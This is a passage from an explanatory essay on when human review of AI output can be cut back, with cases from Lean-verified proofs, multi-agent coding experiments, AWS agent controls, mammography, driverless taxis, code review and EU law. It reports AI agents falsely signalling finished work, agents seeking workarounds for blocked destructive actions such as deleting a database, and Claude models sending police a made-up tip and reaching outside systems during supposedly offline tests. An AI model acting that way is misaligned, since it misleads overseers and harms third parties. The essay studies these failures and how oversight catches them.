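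Switching vendors may not be enough, because rival companies train their models on overlapping public data. Ghanem proposes measuring how much two particular systems' failures overlap instead of assuming that systems from separate companies fail independently. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the article's central claim, that AI systems that write, defend and attack software all fail together when they share an origin.

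When AI checkers tend to miss the same errors, a different kind of checker, such as a person, may be more useful than another AI. Suppose an AI checker misses 10 percent of errors. Adding a second AI that also misses 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5 percent of errors uncaught. Adding a person who misses 30 percent, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's, leaves only 3 percent, so the person helps more despite being a much weaker checker. The person loses this advantage if the correlation between their misses and the AI's exceeds about 0.18, which could easily happen if they read the AI's verdict first. The person also costs far more. For the errors it covers, conventional software that applies fixed rules may be as independent of the AI as a person is, and cheaper than either.

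### Machine-checked proofs

The best case for removing the human checker is in mathematics. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI writes definitions, a theorem, and a proof. Lean's core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules of logic. It rejects an invalid step no matter how persuasive the step is or who wrote it, so it can catch errors that the language model that found the proof would miss.

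In November 2026, AI systems used Lean to verify proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula written out in full has about 2.4 quintillion terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), the work in the best known method for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that no method for computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication could avoid such rapid growth.

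Anthropic published its proof on November 23. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the argument, wrote a 70-page paper, and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. No human mathematician had checked the proof when it appeared. OpenAI released its own proof, with 440,000 lines of Lean, less than four hours later, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

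Nobody needs to referee the steps of these proofs, but someone does need to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one Valiant had in mind. As 新智元 points out, Lean doesn't test whether an assumption is missing or a definition has changed. If a definition accidentally let a calculation use each intermediate result only once, the proof would rule out only a restricted class of methods, and Lean would still accept it as a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

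The conjecture's exact wording matters. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A theorem saying that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false. Claude's paper covers every field (a number system with the usual four operations), so it needs a different formula to separate VP from VNP in fields where 1 + 1 = 0.

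Reading the definitions and the final statement takes far less work than checking 73,000 lines. Having two proofs also helps. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. An error in one company's definitions may not appear in the other's, although two models could misread Valiant in the same way.

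OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, raised a similar question about wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the Lean check without trusting the company. But the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem lists several alternative statements, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Readers had to compare the theorem with the prize description to find this out, because either the broader or the narrower result could have passed Lean.

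Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts so long that few results justified the effort. OpenAI's model translated and verified a Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that mathematicians no longer need to write Lean themselves because AI can generate it.

An AI could also compare the formal statement with Valiant's original paper, and might do so better than most mathematicians. The firm or journal would then rely on an ordinary AI check, with an ordinary error rate, for the one step Lean doesn't check. Published definitions settle what the words in a famous conjecture mean, but there are none for a client's request for "a fair summary of the dispute." The client would have to say what fairness requires before software could prove that a summary was fair.

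### Software tests

Software tests are the closest equivalent in everyday work, but they are much weaker than proofs because an ordinary test runs the program only on chosen examples, while a proof can cover every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so testing all of them at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. An invoice program could pass every test on ordinary sales and still fail on refunds if nobody tested one.

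*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to evaluate and operate coding agents, describes a code change that passes its tests and looks fine to the reviewer, though the tests may never have covered the behaviour that matters. In an experiment with 50 tasks and four models, one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them, so the agent's own signal that it had finished was very weak evidence of success.

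An agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake twice. If it wrongly assumes that a discount applies after tax, it may write a test that expects the wrong total, and the program will pass. More tests based on the same assumption would not catch the error. A firm can generate hundreds of random inputs to reach cases nobody thought of, but it still needs a correct rule to check the results against.

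AWS therefore suggests that people focus on whether the written specification solves the right problem, instead of reading every changed line. AWS also has a second AI compare the code with that specification. But it still recommends human approval for most code changes, especially those that affect security, and suggests automating approval for low-risk changes first.

### Teams of AI agents

A firm could also have several agents check each other's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes AI teams as careful as a single agent. They used five Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

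In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100-patient test set included 28 patients with sepsis, so meeting the 95 percent requirement meant treating at least 27 of them. Even if the program discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

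In one task, building a program to detect sepsis, either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two most capable models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

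Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow coders or the manager. Neither did telling reviewers to focus on safety or giving the agents a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, worked better, though not for every model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which brought the teams close to the single agent's level in nearly every case.

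The main problem in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents working on separate modules were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fits the news recommender less well. It also relies on another Claude model's reading of the agents' transcripts, and that model might share the agents' blind spots. The sepsis scores, however, come from patient records.

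These results partly support the rejoinder, because the safety lead was itself an AI. The team needed an agent with the job and the authority to fix the whole program, and adding reviewers without that authority achieved little. Since every agent in a team ran on the same model, the experiment can't show whether reviewers from another company would have done better.

The researchers also used the single agent's behaviour as their target, so a team that matches it has not necessarily made the right trade-off. A hospital would have to decide how much to spend to avoid missing a sepsis case. If it gives its agents two goals that they can't both meet, the agents will make that decision instead.

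### Automatic limits instead of approvals

Another way to do without a human checker is to restrict what an AI agent can do. Amazon is a prominent advocate of this approach. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's advice to the US standards agency NIST, which asked for comments in January 2026. It recommends starting with fixed controls outside the agent that determine which tools, operations and data the agent can use. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker, because an attacker can hide a contrary instruction in a document the agent reads.

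AWS also warns of approval fatigue and says that requiring people to approve every action shifts the liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, predicted in an interview with The Register that reviewers' work would soon decline from good to poor. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Amazon combines bans on destructive actions with a ceiling on each agent's permissions and narrower rules for each task.

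A limit reduces L, the cost of an error in the break-even rule, rather than the error rate. In the earlier case, where a rare invoice sends $1 million to the wrong account, blocking every payment above $10,000 until a person approves it would cut the average loss from $100 per invoice to at most $1, even if the agent made just as many mistakes. The limit applies equally to the first invoice and the millionth, and the reviewer sees only the large payments.

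But a permitted action can still be wrong. The agent could send thousands of $9,000 payments to the wrong suppliers without breaking the rule. Brandwine also describes agents that fixate on a destructive plan, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another way to carry it out when they lack permission. Explaining to the agent why the action would do harm worked much better than simply refusing it, but an explanation in a prompt is not the kind of fixed control that AWS recommends as a starting point.

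In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent stays within specified rules. In *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the case for it by saying that an agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of steps has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. (The exact figure is 37 percent if errors are independent.) Garman argues against having people check each step and says proof can replace it.

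The proof helps more when a larger share of errors break a rule. If the agent corrects itself after a rule stops an error, its chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly rises to 90 percent when the rules stop nine errors in ten, but only to 41 percent when they stop one in ten. Greenlight drafts rules from a company's documents and the agent's past behaviour, then translates them into logic. Garman's claim that this leaves no chance of misinterpretation can apply only to the logical rules. An outdated document could produce a bad rule that the agent then follows perfectly, so someone has to compare the rules with what the company wants, just as a mathematician has to read the theorem in Lean.

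Amazon Web Services (AWS) wants people to make the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as moving money or changing valuable data. It proposes recording what the AI agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. As the evidence accumulates, each type of operation would move from approval beforehand to review afterwards, and eventually to full autonomy. Some limits would stay in place however well the agent performed.

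Amazon also sells the infrastructure for running these agents, and *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) notes that human approvals slow customers' use of it. Amazon's criticism of approvals could still be right, since experiments by outside researchers support it. But according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents in its own retail operations that internal documents linked to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Tighter limits on the agent might not have prevented that incident, because a person made the change.

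## What happened where human checks were kept, moved or removed

Hospitals, taxi companies and software firms have cut back human checks on individual cases, and some have measured the results. Their records show how errors are found when people no longer review every output, and how long that takes.

### Breast screening with fewer second readings

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9,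 and two read each one that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload, which leaves about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

Missed cancers can't be identified at the time of screening, so researchers count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, or about 82 cancers against 93.

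The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was not much worse, which they defined in advance as no more than 20 percent more interval cancers. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its goal. It did not establish the 12 percent reduction in AusDoc's headline, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

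Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5 percent. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Most of the improvement comes from the roughly 76 extra detections, and only a little from the 11 fewer misses. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and finding them early is useful. Others might never have harmed the patient, who is then treated unnecessarily. The trial's results don't yet show how many of the extra cancers are of each kind.

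Patients find most of the errors, when a lump or other symptom sends them to a doctor. That can take two years, but health services record the diagnosis, so researchers can trace it back to the mammogram.

At least one radiologist still read each mammogram. The trial is good evidence that a screening programme can drop most second readings, but it did not test letting AI clear the low-scoring mammograms by itself.

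### Medical systems that act without a clinician

A few medical systems do make decisions without human review. The oldest in regular use, IDx-DR, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. People with diabetes used to need an eye specialist for this check, but in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to do it without one. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

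*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87.2 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have more than mild disease, it would miss about 13 and send about 84 others to a specialist unnecessarily.

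Those error rates look high compared with a careful specialist's, but many patients never see a specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, offering half the automated test during a clinic visit and referring the other half to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 percent in the second. Because most referred patients don't keep the appointment, a test that misses one case in eight still finds far more disease than referral does.

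A specialist examines every patient the software refers and so finds false alarms at the next appointment. But nobody examines the patients it clears, so a missed case can stay hidden until the following year's test or until the patient's sight gets worse.

Radiologists traditionally report on all chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports by itself on X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the others to a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had noted abnormalities in 72.3 percent of these.

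The tool would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which is only 7.8 percent of the radiologists' total workload. It would also have cleared about 10 abnormal ones. So roughly one in 13 of the X-rays that no radiologist would have seen were abnormal, even though the tool missed less than 1 percent of abnormalities. The proportion was this high because 72 percent of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 10 percent did, as might happen in a group of mostly healthy people, one in 280 of the X-rays cleared by the same tool would be abnormal. The error rate among unreviewed cases depends on how common abnormalities are among a hospital's patients, so the hospital can't determine it from a published sensitivity figure alone.

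Utah has gone further with prescription renewals, which normally require a clinician's approval. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew common prescriptions for chronic conditions, under a temporary agreement that relaxes state rules. The pilot excludes controlled drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

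If 250 renewals contained no errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2 percent. But if one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient, there is a 78 percent chance that the first 250 include no such case. Before the launch, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plans agreed with doctors' 99.2 percent of the time. However, choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. After the first 250 renewals, the pharmacist who fills the prescription and the patient who takes it are best placed to find an error.

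Reviewing each class of medicine separately is sensible. Jarmak likewise advises firms not to count a coding agent's good results in one class of action as evidence about another.

### Driverless taxis

Companies developing self-driving cars first put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when needed. This is the kind of vigilance task Bainbridge warned about, and it failed in the expected way in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The board also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly.

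Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Remote workers still help when a car can't interpret a scene, such as a lane half closed by roadworks. They can answer a question sent by the car or suggest a path, while the software keeps driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They can't watch every car, so they depend on the software to detect when it needs help.

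The arrangement also depends on the cars not all needing help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treated most of the dark junctions as four-way stops, as the law requires, but some sent remote workers requests for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than people could answer them, and stationary cars blocked traffic.

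*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Waymo's driverless cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. By June 2025 the cars had covered 96 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers and 80 percent fewer with any injury.

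The human crash figures in this comparison are estimates. Drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to adjust the figures upward, whereas Waymo records even slight contact. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo chose where its cars operate, and during this period they rarely carried passengers on motorways. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo.

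Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because other people file them. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The reduction was still 90 percent when they compared Waymo only with human drivers in recent car models. Errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

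Deaths are harder to assess because fatal crashes are rare with human drivers too. Using the reasoning behind the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The record at 96 million miles gave good evidence about serious injuries but not about deaths.

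None of these studies compares Waymo's cars with and without a safety driver, but the break-even rule gives a rough estimate of whether one would be worth the cost. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the taxi averages 15 miles an hour, supervision costs $2 million per million miles. Waymo's cars have been in slightly less than one injury crash per million miles, so even a safety driver who prevented every one would cost more than $2 million per crash avoided. Most injury crashes do much less damage than that, and no safety driver could prevent them all, since other road users cause many of them. The same calculation would favour keeping the driver in an early prototype that needed human intervention every few thousand miles.

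People in and around a car notice a crash immediately, and US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but regulators still rely on the companies to report fully. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a car from Waymo's rival Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Cruise disputed this. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with human drivers back in its cars.

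Crash statistics also miss errors that hurt nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to identify at least 19 occasions when Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. Some of these came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and in December the company recalled the software on its fleet. Unlike a single human driver's mistake, a software fault affects every car in the fleet until the company corrects it.

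### Code review in software companies

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

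The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The requests also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to individual developers' own use of AI. They can't tell how much of the rest came from AI, because it reached everyone in the same months.

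The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review, which went from covering about 19 percent of pull requests to 84 percent. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because the total grew, people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

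Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of requests, down from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many requests without comment. A count of approvals would have suggested that reviewers were doing more, although visible scrutiny per person had hardly changed.

Measured errors did not rise. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which remove a change after it has caused trouble, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. If human reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes that the automated reviewers missed, the most likely sign would have been a rise in reverts.

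The results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline, because reverts miss faults that nobody has noticed, security holes that nobody has exploited, and code that becomes expensive to maintain. The number of bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, faster than the number of pull requests overall, but He and colleagues had no data to show whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The company may also have steered safer changes towards AI, or kept human reviewers on the riskier ones.

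*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests to the public code of AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the period studied, 17 percent of requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents came into use. The rate for requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

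That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. Among contributors they call fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Even the earlier rate, from before they had agents, was lower than that of other contributors. Many AI-written requests show no sign of AI use, so the true difference between human and AI code could be larger or smaller.

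In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Human review could be slowing releases, along with testing and deciding what to build, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. A firm that dropped review to speed up its releases would be assuming that review was the main cause of the delay, which these figures don't show.

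Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most advanced models, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Steering usually happens before or during the writing, so this figure isn't comparable with the 68 percent of pull requests that people reviewed at He and colleagues' company. A developer can direct an agent closely and still approve its code without reading it. The figure also doesn't measure how much time people spent steering, since one sentence of instruction and an afternoon of rewriting would both count.

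In most of these companies, automated tests, monitoring software, customers or the next developer to work on the code catch the errors that escape review. Tests and monitoring usually detect them within minutes or days, and a developer can often undo the faulty change just as quickly.

### AI agents on live systems

An AI agent can visit thousands of websites unattended, with nobody checking whose form it is filling in before it submits it. Its developer may only learn what it did from the logs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models had done things on real websites that the company did not intend, such as submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so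 far had "minimal real-world impact".

In one test, a model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the form to send the police a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. No person checked the model's actions before they reached the website.

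The model sent the tip on July 18. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable. The recipient's spam filter limited the damage, and would have done so even if Anthropic had never found the tip.

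In the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained access to outside companies' systems during earlier security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. GovTech reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had detected this at the time. Anthropic found it only when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI.

That search missed one incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company overlooked a set of transcripts and found a fourth case in August, about seven months after it happened. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts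 would need about 77 working years, so at this scale human reviewers can only look at what software selects for them. When Claude reviews Claude's work, it may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

These reports don't provide an error rate. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would be misleading, because in most of those runs the model probably couldn't reach an outside system. The October cases came from other kinds of testing and use, and Anthropic describes only the ones it has identified so far.

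Harm can accumulate when detection is late. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 does harm, a developer who notices the problem after a day has one harmful action to deal with, rather than the 81 there would be after 81 days. By then, each one may also be harder to put right, because people may have acted on false information or passed it on, and the affected organisations may have deleted records needed to investigate. The developer may also have given the agent more freedom during the delay because its record looked clean.

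Anthropic responded by changing its training and switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. It did not propose that people approve every action.

### Why the results differ

Four features of the work explain much of the difference between these fields.

| Field | When errors usually come to light | Whether people can undo them | Worst likely loss from one error | Who counts the errors |
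|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Up to two years later | Partly, though the cancer may have grown | One patient's life | Researchers, from diagnosis records |
| Driverless taxis | At once for crashes, later for other violations | No | Several lives | Companies, which must report crashes |
| Company software | Within minutes to months | Usually, by reverting the change | A breach or failure affecting every customer | The company, mostly through reverts and fixes |
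| Agents on live websites | When someone searches the logs | Depends on the action | Depends on what the agent can reach | The developer, in later searches |

Driverless taxis have some of the most serious worst-case losses, but they operate with far less human checking per decision than mammography does. The size of the worst loss therefore doesn't decide which systems keep their human supervisors. One reason for the difference is that a safety driver has a second or two to notice a danger and react, after hours in which nothing happened, while a radiologist can study an image for as long as it takes.

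The other reason is that crashes are hard to hide. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because police, insurers and injured people keep records of crashes independently of the company. Breast screening has slower feedback, but its records are just as independent. In both fields, people outside the company that sells the system can find out if it gets worse.

Software companies are in nearly the opposite position. Most of their errors are easy to undo, which keeps the loss in the break-even rule low and makes it reasonable to cut back human review before anyone has proved that this is safe. The exceptions are changes that a company can't reverse, such as one that exposes customers' data. Companies can learn little about these from a low revert rate, because a few of them can do more damage than thousands of ordinary bugs. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance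 which changes may go through without a human reviewer and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

When agents work on live websites, their errors are detected slowly and nobody has set a limit on the losses in advance. Developers often lack even the error count that the break-even rule needs, so a log that shows no errors can mean either that the agent is reliable or that nobody has looked in the right place. Until developers have that count, restricting what an agent can access is better supported than assuming it needs no supervision because nobody has complained.

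Removing a human check can be hard to reverse. Cruise could put people back behind the wheel within months because experienced drivers are easy to hire. If a screening programme responded to the MASAI results by training fewer radiologists, it could not restore double reading as quickly, because a new radiologist needs years of training. It would have to notice any decline in the AI's accuracy while it still had enough radiologists to take over, and a decline would take up to two years to show up in interval cancers.

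## Who answers for an automated decision

Contrary to the last step of the argument, people may want more from the human than accuracy. Suppose a bank's software, which is right more often than the bank's loan officers, refuses a woman a loan. She may still want to know why. If she thinks it used the wrong income, she will want someone to look again, and if the mistake made her lose a house, she may want compensation. She may also feel that a person should have made the decision, however good the software is.

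People often call all of this accountability and conclude that someone must review every case. Most of it takes much less.

An explanation for refusing a loan has to be true and specific enough for the applicant to act on. A bank can provide one if it records which facts the software used and how they affected the result. It shouldn't just ask a language model why it refused the loan, because Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's written reasoning can leave out the cue that determined its answer. A loan officer's memory of a decision made months earlier isn't very reliable either.

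Replacing an employee with an automated system changes little about who pays compensation. Employers generally pay for their employees' mistakes at work already, and a loan officer couldn't pay for a house.

Current European law requires a person to be involved in an appeal, and there are good practical reasons for this. The applicant may have facts that the software never received, and running the same model again may repeat its mistake. But the person only has to be available when someone appeals. If a bank decides 100,000 applications a year, 2 percent of applicants appeal and each appeal takes an hour, appeals take 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. Having a person spend ten minutes on every application would take more than eight times as long.

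Appeals uncover only the errors that somebody notices and objects to. Nobody appeals against a loan they should not have got, and many people who were wrongly refused give up. A bank that assumes its error rate is low because few appeals succeed will overrate its software, so it still needs to audit a sample of decisions.

| What people want | What it takes | A person on every case? |
|---|---|---|
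| An explanation | An organisation that keeps adequate records | No |
| Compensation | An organisation with enough money or insurance | No |
| An appeal | A person on call who can change the result | Only on disputed cases |
| A decision made by a human | A person who considers the case and decides it | Yes |

### What European law requires

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the leading ruling on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU read it as a general prohibition that applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

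The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In these cases, the GDPR therefore requires a human to be available on request, but not to review every case.

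The SCHUFA case limits how far an organisation can avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of the process. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also pointed out that lenders made the actual decisions.

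According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court of Justice of the EU held that in these circumstances the score itself is an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA, which calculated the score, could say it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain how the score was calculated.

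A score therefore still falls under Article 22 if an employee nearly always follows it. The court didn't say how often a lender must depart from scores before they stop being decisive, so a firm whose staff overrule a tenth of them can't be sure whether Article 22 applies.

A later case shows how much explanation a company owes. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but can keep the algorithm secret. If the company claims that further details are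 trade secrets, it may have to show them to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. A company can meet this duty to explain without having anyone review the decision.

Article 22 stands for now but may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to a European Commission proposal that it says would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft from the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations on the final law are still to come.

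The EU AI Act deals with oversight more directly, though only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness does not always prevent mistakes. Participants in the flight simulator experiments who knew about the bias still overlooked missing warnings.

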